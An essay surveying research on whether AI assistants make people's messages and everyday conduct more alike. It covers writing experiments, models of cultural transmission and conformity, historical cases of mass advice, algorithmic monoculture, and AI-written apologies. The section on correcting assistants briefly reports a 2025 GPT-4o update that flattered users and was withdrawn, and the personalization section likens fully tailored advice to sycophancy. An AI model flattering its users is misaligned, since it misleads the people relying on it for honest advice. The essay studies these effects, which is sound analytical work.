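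Both situations occur in ordinary life. An assistant may make a woman more like other people if she would otherwise have decided on her own how to handle her sister-in-law. In a family where everyone lets insults pass because the others do, an assistant that suggests a private talk could make the family's conduct more varied. But if families everywhere get the same suggestion, the differences between families could still shrink.

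The effect also depends on whether everyone gets the same setup. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by having AI play ten different characters, which produced a varied set of 300 story plots. The paper suggests that stories may converge because everyone uses AI in the same way, not because of a fixed limit on what AI can produce. Nguyen and colleagues' results with mixed models support this. But someone who opens an app to write to her sister-in-law will usually get its default voice.

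### Apologies, dating messages and condolences

It is hard to say how many people use assistants for personal messages. ABC News' *AI chatbots are helping people talk with dating partners* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that a growing number use them to interpret messages from potential partners, draft replies and write dating profiles, but gives no figures. OpenAI's category for personal communication is also of little help because it doesn't separate an apology to a sister from a complaint to a landlord. Some people get this help without opening a chatbot, since the dating app Hinge now has AI features that suggest ways to start a conversation and give feedback on profiles.

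Direct evidence on whether such messages grow alike is just as thin. The best available comes from Agarwal and colleagues' email to a boss, for which GPT-4o's most common suggestions included the phrase "finds you well". In *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) watched eight people use AI to write difficult emails, such as ones asking for a raise or ending a collaboration. One participant complained that the models always open with "I hope this message finds you well" and reported always replacing it with a personal greeting. Another routinely cut the models' long explanations.

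Editing of this kind puts some variety back, but it takes effort. Yao and colleagues built a tool that remembers the greetings and edits a person prefers so that they can reuse them. Sixteen people who tried it rated its drafts higher than those from a standard chatbot. A tool like this could make each person's own messages more alike while keeping them different from other people's. The researchers didn't compare messages across senders, so we don't know whether it does.

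The experts in the ABC News story disagree about how much help daters should accept from AI. Logan Ury of Hinge recommends asking it for feedback and ideas but not copying its messages. Erika Ettin, a dating coach, would let it only proofread what someone has already written. Ettin's rule keeps the thinking human, but it could make messages more uniform than Ury's would if the proofreading turns into rewriting, as it did with the student essays. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, diversity generally held up better when people wrote the final version from AI ideas than when AI finished what people had written.

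Assistants probably affect condolences and apologies differently, because people already write condolences in much the same way. If most unaided notes say "sorry for your loss" and little else, an assistant that asks about the person who died could make them more varied. Apologies depend more on what happened, so they have more variety to lose. An assistant that always has the writer acknowledge the hurt, accept responsibility and promise to do better would make apologies alike in structure, even if every sentence were different.

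A researcher could test this fairly easily by asking several hundred people to apologize for the same offense and letting a random half use their usual assistant. They could then record what each message contains, such as an admission of fault, an excuse or an offer to put things right, and calculate the effective number of combinations in each group.

### From wording to conduct

The writing experiments apply most directly when sending a message is all the person does, as when someone declines an invitation, thanks a host or ends a brief relationship by text. The person can send the assistant's words unchanged, and there is no later step in which senders could behave differently. The main uncertainty is how often people do this. Even in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, where copying saved time and improved the answer, half of the participants declined the offer.

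People cannot paste an assistant's text into a conversation at dinner. Padmakumar and He found that people's own sentences stayed as varied as ever, which suggests that assistants reduce variety much less when people have to supply the words themselves. Yakura and colleagues' experiment shows that people still pick up some of an assistant's vocabulary, at least for a few minutes. A woman talking to her sister-in-law might therefore use an assistant's phrase about valuing the relationship and then say things it did not suggest, especially once her sister-in-law answers.

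Deciding what to do is most like the setting in which AI supplied ideas and people wrote the answers. Those answers kept most of their diversity, which is a reason to expect less homogenization in conduct than in writing. But there are many ways to explain vanishing stars and only a few ways to respond to an insult. People who start from the same idea about dark matter can still write quite different explanations. If two people both decide to talk privately with whoever insulted them, they have made the same choice, even if they word it differently.

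The measures used for writing are also poorly suited to decisions. Texts that favor opposite choices can score as similar, as with the written advice in Rahman and colleagues' study. A curt apology and a tearful one could score as very different, although both writers apologized. The writing experiments are therefore good evidence that people's messages will become more alike, weaker evidence about how they talk, and only limited evidence about whether they will forgive, confront or leave.

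## How shared advice spreads through a population over time

Most experiments so far have lasted minutes or weeks and studied only the people who received the advice. Over years, advice can also reach people who never asked for it. If the woman's private talk with her sister-in-law goes well, her daughter may learn from her example, and a friend who hears about it may try the same thing. The assistants change too, partly because developers train new models on text that users of the old ones wrote.

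Nobody has measured this for everyday conduct. But some theories of how customs spread make fairly definite predictions, and in some historical cases one source changed how millions of families behaved.

### Customs as things that evolve

Researchers in cultural evolution study customs, skills and beliefs roughly as biologists study inherited traits. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines culture as information that people acquire from others and that can affect their behavior. Variation means that different traits exist in a population, such as the four ways of responding to an insult. Transmission occurs when one person passes a trait to another by example or teaching. Selection occurs when some traits become more common because people adopt them more readily.

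Assistants could affect variation, transmission, and selection. They add variation when they suggest something a family has never tried, and they transmit customs when they explain how people usually word a condolence note. Users select by dropping advice that embarrassed them, and raters select by choosing which answers developers reinforce. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes a similar process in language, where norms can change without anyone intending it, and treats text from AI models as one more input that people and institutions then accept or reject.

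Brinkmann and colleagues worry about two opposite outcomes. A few dominant models could reduce cultural diversity, or personalized models could confirm everyone's existing views until people no longer share a common view of the world. Their best example, professional Go, fits neither outcome. Players' decisions barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then improved sharply after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves, but they also began to play moves unlike either AlphaGo's or earlier human ones, so play became more varied even though everyone was learning from the same program.

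Family quarrels may not follow the same pattern as Go. AlphaGo discovered new moves by playing against itself, whereas language models mostly reproduce what people have already written. Go also has a winner, so players soon find out whether a strange move works.

Whether a new practice lasts depends on how easily people can pass it on. In a 2022 experiment described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, people copied an AI's unintuitive but better solution to a problem, which later learners didn't keep. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) reports a more lasting effect. The researchers ran 30 small populations through five generations of eight players, and put three machines in the first generation of half the populations. The machines changed how later generations solved the problem when people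 rarely found the machines' strategy on their own but could easily learn it.

People already know they can have a private talk, so an assistant that recommends one changes how often they choose to do it. Whether that change lasts after they stop using the assistant probably depends on how the talks go.

### One teacher for many learners

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, who developed much of the mathematics of cultural transmission, distinguished learning from parents, from peers and from teachers. The extreme case of learning from a teacher is one-to-many transmission, in which many people learn from a single source. If everyone in a village copies the chief, the village will be uniform, though it may differ a great deal from a village with a different chief. If both villages copy the same chief, the difference between them will disappear as well.

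People in small societies usually have many teachers. Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers*, reanalyzed observations of 50 Aka children and adolescents in the Central African Republic. Only 14% of the adolescents' learning came from parents, and about 61% came from people outside the close family. Adults in other studies remembered learning far more from their families, so the estimate depends on whether researchers observe learning or ask about it. Either way, a young person learns from dozens of people who don't all do things the same way.

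Seki and Ihara's *The rate of cultural change in one-to-many social transmission* cites a mathematical analysis that challenged researchers' common assumption that one-to-many transmission speeds up cultural change. Simple arithmetic shows why the assumption can fail. Suppose each of 100 villagers has a 1% chance per year of inventing a new greeting, and no greeting is better than another. If people copy each other at random, the village gets about one new greeting a year, and each has a 1-in-100 chance of eventually replacing all the others. If everyone copies the chief, only his inventions spread, and he makes about one every hundred years. In both cases the village changes its greeting about once a century, but when everyone copies the chief, the whole village changes at once.

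This reasoning assumes that the chief invents no more often than anyone else. AI companies release new models several times a year and deliberately change how they give advice, so behavior that depended on assistants could change much faster than village greetings. It would also change for everyone at about the same time.

### When people copy the majority

People don't copy at random. In a 1985 book, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analyzed conformist learning, in which people are disproportionately likely to adopt whatever most others do. If *p* is the share of people who follow a custom, a simple version of their model gives the share in the next round as

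$$p' = p + k\,p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where *k* is the strength of conformity. The last factor is positive when more than half the people follow the custom and negative when fewer do, so majorities grow and minorities shrink. As Hewlett and colleagues explain, the result is little variety within groups and a lot between them.

A shared assistant can change such groups abruptly. In one of the two made-up towns, 20% of people confront an offender directly and the rest go to an older relative. Suppose *k* is 0.5, and that after each round of copying, a fixed share of the town confronts someone because an assistant recommended it. If that share is 5%, conformity more than cancels the advice, and the town settles at about 15% confronting. The tipping point is 5.9%, so at 7% the town eventually switches entirely to confronting.

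In the other town, where 80% already confront, advice and conformity both favor confronting. So the towns stay different below the tipping point, because conformity preserves the first town's custom. Above it, conformity helps to end that custom, and the towns end up the same.

This makes early measurements hard to interpret. At 7%, the share of people who confront rises only from 20% to 25% in the first five rounds. It takes 23 rounds to pass half, then only eight more to pass 90%. A researcher who stopped after five rounds would correctly find that the assistant had had a small effect so far, but would miss the later rise.

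Local customs may be harder to shift than the formula suggests, because groups enforce them. Hewlett and colleagues call this concerted transmission and give social norms as an example. Groups that teach this way are slow to accept innovations. When a BaYaka man in the Congo Basin is boastful or aggressive, groups of women mimic and ridicule him. A woman who speaks up at dinner on her AI assistant's advice may face a similar reaction from her husband's family.

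### Cheap advice and what a population knows

Rogers' paradox, named after the anthropologist Alan Rogers, gives a reason to doubt that people will be better informed about how to behave just because an assistant's advice is easy to get. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, reproduced the paradox with 1,000 simulated people in a world where the best behavior has a 1% chance of changing at each step.

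The simulated people can try to work out the best behavior on their own, and they succeed 62.7% of the time after allowing for the penalty for learning this way. Those who find it survive to the next step 93% of the time, and the others 85%. If everyone works alone, an average of 58% of people have the best behavior, which is 0.627 times 0.93.

Now some people copy others, which takes no effort. While copiers are rare, they do better than people who investigate for themselves, so copying spreads. But as fewer people investigate, more of what there is to copy is out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers do no better than investigators, and by then the average is back at 58%.

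Collins and colleagues then added an AI that learns what the whole population does at each step and lets people learn it without effort. The average was still 58%, even when learning from the AI took less effort or was more reliable than learning from other people. Blocking access to the AI whenever people would do better on their own also left the average unchanged. The average did improve when people checked the AI's answer and worked the problem out themselves if it was wrong. If the AI is right 58% of the time, this method succeeds about 84% of the time on the first attempt.

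People can check whether advice worked much more easily for some problems than others. A woman who follows advice on responding to her sister-in-law's insults about her cooking can tell whether the insults stop, but not whether letting them pass would have worked just as well. If people can't check advice, and they experiment less because an assistant always has an answer, a population could keep using advice that no longer suits how families live.

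In another version, each use of the AI reduced a person's own ability to learn by 10%, so seven uses cut it by more than half. When people could copy only the AI, the population ended up less well informed than it did without this reduction. When they could also learn from each other, even though this took more effort, they gradually stopped using the AI and stayed well informed. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) found that several AI systems can also resolve the paradox if something directs each learner to a suitable source. Someone who uses a single AI app has no such system.

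The paradox concerns how well people's behavior suits their circumstances, so it has little direct bearing on how varied that behavior is. It does suggest that a shared adviser's popularity is a poor guide to whether it has improved anything, because people can each have good reasons to use a source that leaves the population no better informed.

### What a shared model does to differences between people

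Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, give the most useful mathematical account of what happens when many people keep consulting one model. They describe each writer's style as a set of probabilities, such as how often she uses one phrase instead of another. At each step she moves partway toward a mixture of her own preferred style and the model's. Over time she settles at

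$$p_i = (1-\lambda)\,r_i + \lambda\,q$$

where $r_i$ is her preferred style, $q$ is the model's, and $\lambda$ is how strongly she conforms to it. How fast she adapts affects how long this takes but not where she ends up.

The same calculation applies to conduct, with ways of handling an insult in place of phrases. If people consult an assistant about one decision in five and follow three-quarters of the advice, about the rate in the British trial, then $\lambda$ is 0.15. If they consult it about four decisions in five, $\lambda$ is 0.6. If one woman would let 90% of insults pass without advice and another would let 30% pass, the gap between them is 60 percentage points. It shrinks by 15%, to 51 points, in the first case and by 60%, to 24 points, in the second.

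The value of 0.15 is probably too high, because it counts people who would have done the same thing without the advice. If they make up 30% of the population, $\lambda$ is about 0.13, and if they make up 70%, it is about 0.04.

A bigger assumption is that people's own habits never change. Because $r_i$ keeps pulling each person back toward their own habits, the differences between people stop shrinking at 85% of their original size. That is reasonable for a writer with a settled style, but children learn how to treat relatives partly by watching their parents. If each generation started from its parents' actual conduct and then consulted an assistant to the same extent, the differences would shrink by 15% with each generation, and about half would be gone after four.

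The model also leaves out other people who influence a person, such as spouses and friends, so it can't produce the tipping points that conformity creates. Its assumption that the assistant gives everyone the same mix of answers is roughly right when people supply little detail, but wrong when the assistant echoes what they already think.

Personalization changes the result a great deal. In one version, developers update a separate model for each person, using a share $\rho$ of feedback from that person and the rest from the population. If everyone conforms equally, the fraction of the original differences that survives is

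$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\rho\lambda}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.6 and two-thirds of the feedback coming from the user, 67% of the differences remain, compared with 40% without personalization. If all the feedback comes from the user, all the differences remain. In the simulations, the differences still dipped temporarily because everyone's model started out the same and took time to adapt to its user.

Full personalization preserves variety in this model because each person's assistant eventually just recommends what that person already does. That is close to sycophancy and has the same drawback, which is that the assistant isn't much use as an adviser.

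### The price of monoculture

Thejaswi and colleagues also ask why writers would choose to conform. In their account, a writer gains from sounding clear and polished and from being distinguishable from other writers, and loses something by departing from her own style. She weighs these effects on herself, but she has no reason to consider that moving toward the model's style also makes other writers stand out less.

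Writers therefore conform more than is best for them as a group. Suppose the weight on sounding polished is 3, and the weights on keeping one's own style and on standing out are both 1. Each writer then moves two-thirds of the way to the model's style, although everyone would be better off if all moved only halfway. The "price of monoculture" is the variety when everyone moves the best distance divided by the variety when people choose for themselves. In this example it is 2.25, with variety measured by squared differences. Kleinberg and Raghavan reached a related conclusion about firms that share a hiring algorithm.

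The price depends heavily on how much people value standing out. If they don't value it at all, the price is 1, and the growing similarity is just useful standardization. A novelist loses something when other novelists start to sound like her. The result is much harder to apply to family quarrels, because it is hard to see what a woman loses when strangers handle their sisters-in-law as she does. Personal messages fall in between, since an apology is worth less if the reader has seen the same one before.

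The basic result also assumes that writers depart from the model's style in unrelated ways. If two people share a quirk and one gives it up, the other may stand out more. Thejaswi and colleagues show that one person's conformity can then benefit someone else.

### The feedback argument

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that the process reinforces itself. In Nautilus' *AI Already Knows Us Too Well* (2025), she describes how chatbots infer users' personalities from their conversations and adapt to them. The chatbots then lead people with similar personalities to similar conclusions, though each person feels that the conclusion is personal. People post these conclusions, developers train new models on the posts, and those models influence the next users. Schneider calls the result "intellectual leveling" and thinks it could extend to behavior.

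She bases this on a large number of chat transcripts that worried users have emailed her, many of them about whether chatbots are conscious. She acknowledges that this is a small and unusual set. The claim about similar users is still plausible, and the mathematics of personalization can be adapted to it. If developers personalized by type of person instead of by individual, with the same two-thirds of feedback coming from the type, differences between types would shrink by 33% and differences within a type by 60%.

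Her claim that the loop keeps making people more alike is harder to defend. Thejaswi and colleagues analyzed a shared model that developers keep retraining on what its users write. If everyone conforms equally, retraining moves the common norm, but the differences between people end up exactly as large as they would be with a model that never changed. Retraining doesn't keep shrinking these differences because each person is still drawn back to their own habits, and the new model reflects those habits.

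Retraining can even undo some of the narrowing. If a model starts out recommending a private talk to everyone, and developers keep retraining it to match what people do, it eventually stops favoring private talks and its advice matches the average of people's own habits. Individuals still become more alike, since each now uses a mix of all the responses, but the population's overall mix goes back to what it was.

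This depends on the new model copying people's conduct accurately, which real training probably doesn't achieve. Zhang and colleagues found a typicality bias in ratings, which makes common answers even more common. The table shows the effect of a moderate version of this bias on the made-up quarrel, calculated by squaring each response's share and rescaling the results. The effective number of responses starts at 3.60.

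| The assistant's advice | Effective number, λ = 0.15 | Effective number, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Always a private talk, never retrained | 3.47 | 2.36 |
| Retrained repeatedly to match what people do | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| Exaggerates common responses, trained once | 3.52 | 3.24 |
| Exaggerates common responses, retrained repeatedly | 3.50 | 2.35 |

The last two rows show that the loop adds almost nothing at low reliance, because most of what people do still comes from their own habits. At high reliance, each new model exaggerates a pattern that the previous one had already exaggerated, and the effective number falls from 3.24 to 2.35. Schneider's worry is therefore reasonable for a population that relies on assistants for most decisions, but people now rely on them far less than that.

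Her argument gets some further support when writers conform to different degrees. In simulations with 100 writers whose conformity ranged from almost none to almost complete, retraining the model left about 19% less spread than keeping it fixed. With a fixed model, the writers who conform most end up near its style, which may be far from everyone else's. Retraining brings that style closer to the other writers. Retraining also gives the most independent writers the most influence, because someone with a $\lambda$ of 0.1 counts nine times as much toward the final norm as someone with 0.9.

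Models deteriorate when they learn only from other models. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two language models on model-generated text for ten generations of 50,000 passages each. Rare forms disappeared before common ones, and the link between sentence structure and meaning first strengthened, then weakened. Keeping only the passages that best communicated their content prevented the later weakening, but discarding the same number at random did not. People could similarly keep conduct from deteriorating by dropping advice that went badly, if they can tell that it did.

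A loop that included people would be much less extreme, and so far there is little sign that it is narrowing their vocabulary. Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026), in *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*, examined research abstracts from 2010 to 2025. Words and punctuation associated with AI became much more common from 2023, but total vocabulary grew slightly faster than before, and the most common words changed more from year to year.

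This result is evidence against a rapid collapse, but not against all narrowing. A larger body of text contains more distinct words, so growth in the number of abstracts may explain part of the result. The total vocabulary could also grow while individual authors became more alike.

### Infant sleep and soap operas

Mass advice on family life is much older than AI. Between 1943 and 1988, books on child care recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts, based on untested theory. In a 2005 review, Ruth Gilbert and colleagues compared that advice with the studies available at the time. By 1970, the pooled evidence showed that babies who slept on their fronts had about three times the odds of sudden infant death of those who slept on their backs. The reviewers estimate that acting on this evidence in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the United Kingdom and at least 50,000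 across Europe, the United States and Australasia.

Parents quickly changed how they put babies to sleep after the advice changed. The American Academy of Pediatrics began recommending in 1992 that babies sleep on their backs or sides. According to a national telephone survey that Marian Willinger and colleagues published in 1998, the share of American babies whose parents usually put them to sleep on their fronts fell from 70% in 1992 to 24% in 1996. Sudden infant deaths fell by about 38% over the same period.

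These figures fit the theory of one-to-many transmission quite well, since a practice that had lasted for decades reversed within four years of experts changing their minds. They also show that a measure of variety can miss a large change in behavior. If sleeping positions are grouped into front and all others, the effective number of options was 1.84 in 1992 and 1.74 in 1996. Variety rose and then fell back to almost the same level, even though at least 46% of families were doing something different from what they would have done four years earlier.

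Television lowered birth rates in Brazil without giving viewers explicit advice. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea studied the network Globo, which reached different areas in different years. Its soap operas showed unusually small families. In 115 soap operas broadcast between 1965 and 1999, 72% of the main female characters under 50 had no children and 21% had one. Using census data from 1970 to 1991, the researchers compared the change in women's chances of giving birth after the signal arrived with the change elsewhere. Globo's arrival reduced a woman's yearly chance of giving birth by about half a percentage point, or roughly 5%.

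The effect was strongest among poorer women, who tended to have more children, so it probably brought social classes closer together. Parents also copied characters' names. In areas with Globo, there was a 33% chance that the 20 most popular names for newborns included that of a main character from that year's soap operas, compared with 8.5% elsewhere. This is good evidence that the programs themselves mattered, not just something else that arrived with television.

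Robert Jensen and Emily Oster found larger changes in India. They followed women in 180 villages from 2001 to 2003, and 21 of the villages got cable television during that time. Compared with women in the other villages, women in those 21 became less likely to call wife-beating acceptable or to prefer sons, and they had fewer pregnancies. Within two years, 45% to 70% of the difference between rural and urban attitudes and behavior had disappeared.

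Of these cases, that last result comes closest to direct evidence of homogenization, because it concerns a gap between groups and includes behavior. But cable companies didn't choose villages at random, and women may have learned from television which answers sounded modern. Neither television study reports whether families within a village became more alike. Still, if watching urban characters on television can close half the gap between village and city, an adviser that answers people's own questions probably has some such effect too.

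### How assistants differ from manuals and television

AI assistants reach more people than any manual did, but for any one kind of decision, a popular manual may well have reached a larger share of the people facing it than assistants do today. Benjamin Spock's book on baby care, which recommended from the 1950s that babies sleep on their fronts, sold about 50 million copies over half a century. Far more people now use ChatGPT every week, but most of them never ask it about their relatives, whereas almost everyone who bought Spock's book had a baby to look after.

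An assistant can adjust its advice to what a user tells it, which should preserve some variety. A mother who read in a book that babies should sleep on their fronts couldn't get advice that took her baby's early birth into account, but an assistant might give her different advice if she mentioned it. However, an assistant can also answer her doubts until she is persuaded, which should make her more likely to follow a standard recommendation. The historical cases can't show which effect is stronger, because books and soap operas weren't interactive.

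People could also see that the older sources were shared. People in a Brazilian town knew that their neighbors were watching the same program, so they could discuss it, make fun of it or decide to be different. Similarly, speakers seem to have dropped "delve" once they knew it was a sign of AI. People consult assistants in private, so they can't see that others got the same answer and have no reason to avoid it for being common.

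Companies can correct an assistant far faster than publishers could replace millions of books. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users complained that it flattered them. But flattery is easy to notice in a single conversation. The advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts went uncorrected for two decades after the evidence was available because the harm was rare, so hardly any parent could have learned from experience that the advice was wrong. Researchers could find the pattern only because countries record infant deaths and their causes. No country records family quarrels and the advice that preceded them, so a company could take years to learn that its advice about relatives was bad, even if it could then fix it within a week.

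## What is lost and gained when people act alike

Researchers have studied the costs of algorithmic monoculture most closely in hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that firms can all be worse off sharing a hiring algorithm, even if it judges candidates better than any firm's own recruiter.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use either its own recruiter's ranking or the algorithm's, which is the same for both firms. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

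In a made-up example, one of three candidates is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. A recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%, so it is more accurate. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
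|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 41.25% | 38% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both use it. Each then has a 40% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, compared with 41.25% if both had used their own recruiters. The chance is lower because when the first firm misses her, the second has to choose from the same faulty list and finds her only half the time. An independent recruiter would have found her 65% of the time.

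The loss is small here, as it is in the paper's examples. In one case with three candidates, the two firms together did about 4% worse when they shared the algorithm. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when each firm chooses its advice in its own interest, the total value of the people hired is on average at least half of what the best choice of advice would achieve. (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the earlier paper.) This holds for any number of firms and sources of advice, as long as each source is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If bias can make the right order only half as likely as the wrong one, the guarantee drops to a fifth.

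Hardly any of this applies to personal advice. The firms are worse off because only one can hire the outstanding candidate, but a woman who talks privately to her sister-in-law doesn't stop anyone else from doing the same. In the model, a candidate is also worth the same to every firm, whereas a response that suits one family may be wrong for another. Dating is the main exception because people do compete for partners, though they disagree about who is most desirable.

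### Which objections survive

Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the best-known objection fails even for hiring. The objection is that someone the shared algorithm ranks badly will be unable to get a job anywhere, but if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one however firms choose whom to hire. Hedden and Raghavan find considerations on both sides of another worry, that monoculture leaves people less able to improve their chances by their own efforts.

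Hedden and Raghavan's reply about exclusion is weaker for personal life, because there is no fixed number of friendships or relationships. If every assistant advised people to give up on a date who takes two days to answer a message, slow repliers could lose out everywhere, since nobody has to go on a second date the way a firm with a vacancy eventually has to hire someone. Hedden and Raghavan accept that exclusion can get worse in such settings, and give the example of film awards, which could all go to the same actor.

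They take two objections about information more seriously. One is that many independent judges together know more than any one of them. The other, which they find perhaps the most compelling, is that people who share a source of advice may stop exploring alternatives.

Hedden and Raghavan study exploration by imagining people who choose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each person plays whichever machine has paid better so far. If the better machine has an unlucky start, everyone who relies on the same record abandons it, and nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake. They prove that, over a long enough time, people who share one record are more likely to misidentify the better machine than people divided into groups with separate records. For example, if each group has a 20% chance of wrongly abandoning the better machine, the chance that ten independent groups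 all do so is about one in ten million.

This argument fits personal advice better than it fits hiring, because it depends on anyone being able to choose any option, whatever others choose. However, a few people who ignore the advice or have unusual preferences can explore enough for everyone. In the British trial, about a quarter of those who received personal advice did not report following it, so some people would probably keep trying alternatives. A bigger problem is that companies seldom learn how a quarrel turned out, so nobody keeps the record of results that the model requires.

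### A hundred mistakes or a thousand

Shared advice distributes mistakes differently, even if it is wrong no more often than separate advice. Suppose 1,000 couples each ask for advice on the same problem, and the advice is wrong one time in ten. If each couple has an independent adviser, about 100 couples get bad advice, give or take 10. If a single adviser gives them all the same answer, the average is still 100, but there is a nine in ten chance that no couple gets bad advice and a one in ten chance that all 1,000 do.

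Most real cases fall somewhere in between. For *n* couples and an error rate of *p*, the standard deviation of the number who get bad advice is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{n\,p(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two couples' errors.

| Source of advice | Average number of couples badly advised | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent advisers | 100 | 9.5 |
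| 1,000 advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 | 100 | 95 |
| Four independent assistants, with 250 couples each | 100 | 150 |
| One shared assistant | 100 | 300 |

The second row probably describes friends and relatives better than the first. Hedden and Raghavan point out that people make correlated errors because they share a culture, biases and information. For example, a generation of mothers may all have read the same bad book. If the correlation is about 0.1, switching from friends to one assistant roughly triples the standard deviation, compared with a more than thirtyfold increase if the friends' errors were fully independent.

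This extra risk may not matter if the harm to one couple doesn't affect the others, because each couple still has a one-in-ten chance of bad advice and the expected total harm is the same. But a thousand failures at once could overwhelm the relatives and counselors who would normally help. A shared mistake is also harder to detect, because there is no comparison group when everyone has done the same thing.

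However, when everyone uses one assistant, a single correction reaches them all, whereas independent advisers will keep giving bad advice to about 100 of every 1,000 couples year after year. Discovering the shared mistake may still take decades, as with infant sleep.

### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for variety in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that since people don't know in advance which ways of life are best, a society needs different people to try different ones. He also thought that people develop judgment by making choices, and that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs no ability except imitation.

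People can learn from others' experiments in living only if they can see the results. Neighbors notice when someone joins a commune, but families seldom tell strangers how they handled an insult at dinner. An AI assistant could help such private experiments spread by suggesting an approach that only families in another country have tried.

Mill's point about judgment is harder to answer, but it concerns whether people choose for themselves, which is separate from whether they act alike. People who followed an assistant that picked its recommendations by lottery would behave in varied ways without exercising any judgment. And if a thousand women each thought carefully about an insult and all decided on a private talk, Mill would have no reason to object, because each would have made her own choice.

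In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page turned the idea that variety helps a group into a mathematical model. In their simulations, problem solvers with different search rules look for the highest number in a large circle of numbers. When one solver gets stuck, another continues from there. Randomly chosen teams did better than teams of the best individual performers, because the best performers had similar rules and got stuck in the same places.

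The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed". The theorem that accompanies their simulations assumes much of what it is supposed to prove. It assumes that whenever the group falls short of the best solution, someone in the population can improve on the group's answer, and it allows the team of top performers to consist of copies of one solver. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends the criticism and derives an opposite theorem, "Ability trumps diversity", from assumptions it presents as a fairer comparison. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication of the simulations and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when.

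Copies of one solver are quite a good model of a population that consults one AI, though a poor model of a team of experts. If the AI has a blind spot, asking it a thousand times won't help much. In other ways, Hong and Page's setting is unlike family life. Their solvers all work on the same problem, recognize a better answer when they see one, and pass it on. In a family, an approach that worked with one sister-in-law may not work with another, and the woman who discovered it may never tell anyone.

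### Tactics that wear out

Some advice works only while few people follow it. Suppose people on a dating app get a reply to 20% of the opening messages they write themselves. An opening suggested by an assistant gets a reply 30% of the time when hardly anyone uses it, but the rate falls steadily as more people adopt it, reaching 10% when everyone does. People have a reason to switch to it until half of them are using it, at which point both kinds of message get a 20% reply rate. The average reply rate would be highest, at 21.25%, if only a quarter of people used the suggestion.

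The price of monoculture measures the same kind of conflict between what is best for each person and what is best for everyone. But the people in this example end up no worse off than before the assistant existed. Overuse of a tactic also tends to correct itself, because people stop using the tactic when it stops working. Most advice about relatives, such as listening to a sister-in-law before answering her, works just as well when everyone follows it.

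### Apologies that cost nothing

Apologies may also lose value because assistants make them easy to write. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, explain that a good apology is evidence about the mind of the person who makes it. The effort shows that she values the relationship enough to spend time on it, and the details show that she understands what she did and why it hurt, which makes her less likely to do it again. An assistant can write an eloquent, detailed apology even when the sender has put little thought into it.

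Suppose half of the people who hurt someone are truly sorry. Without AI, 80% of those who are sorry and 20% of those who aren't write a thoughtful apology, so 80% of thoughtful apologies come from people who mean it. With an assistant's help, 95% of those who are sorry and 80% of those who aren't write one, and the share from people who mean it falls to 54%.

The effect of AI-written messages on relationships depends on whether recipients realize that AI may have written them. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) showed 647 Americans an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note from a close friend or an application for a nanny job. ChatGPT had written all the emails, but the researchers varied what they told participants about who wrote them. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and thoughtfulness. The researchers standardized the ratings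 so that 0 is the overall average.

| What participants heard about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it without AI | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI generated all of it | −0.94 |

People judged Alex harshly when they knew that AI had written the email, but didn't suspect it on their own. Even those told that AI may or may not have written it rated Alex as if the chance of AI authorship were only about 19%. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

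None of these emails was an apology, but in an April 2026 article for The Conversation, Molnar described the same pattern in two experiments that did include an emailed apology, with more than 1,300 people. Frequent users of AI were no more suspicious than people who never used it. All of these participants judged imaginary senders, though, and a wife may well notice if her husband suddenly writes like a counselor.

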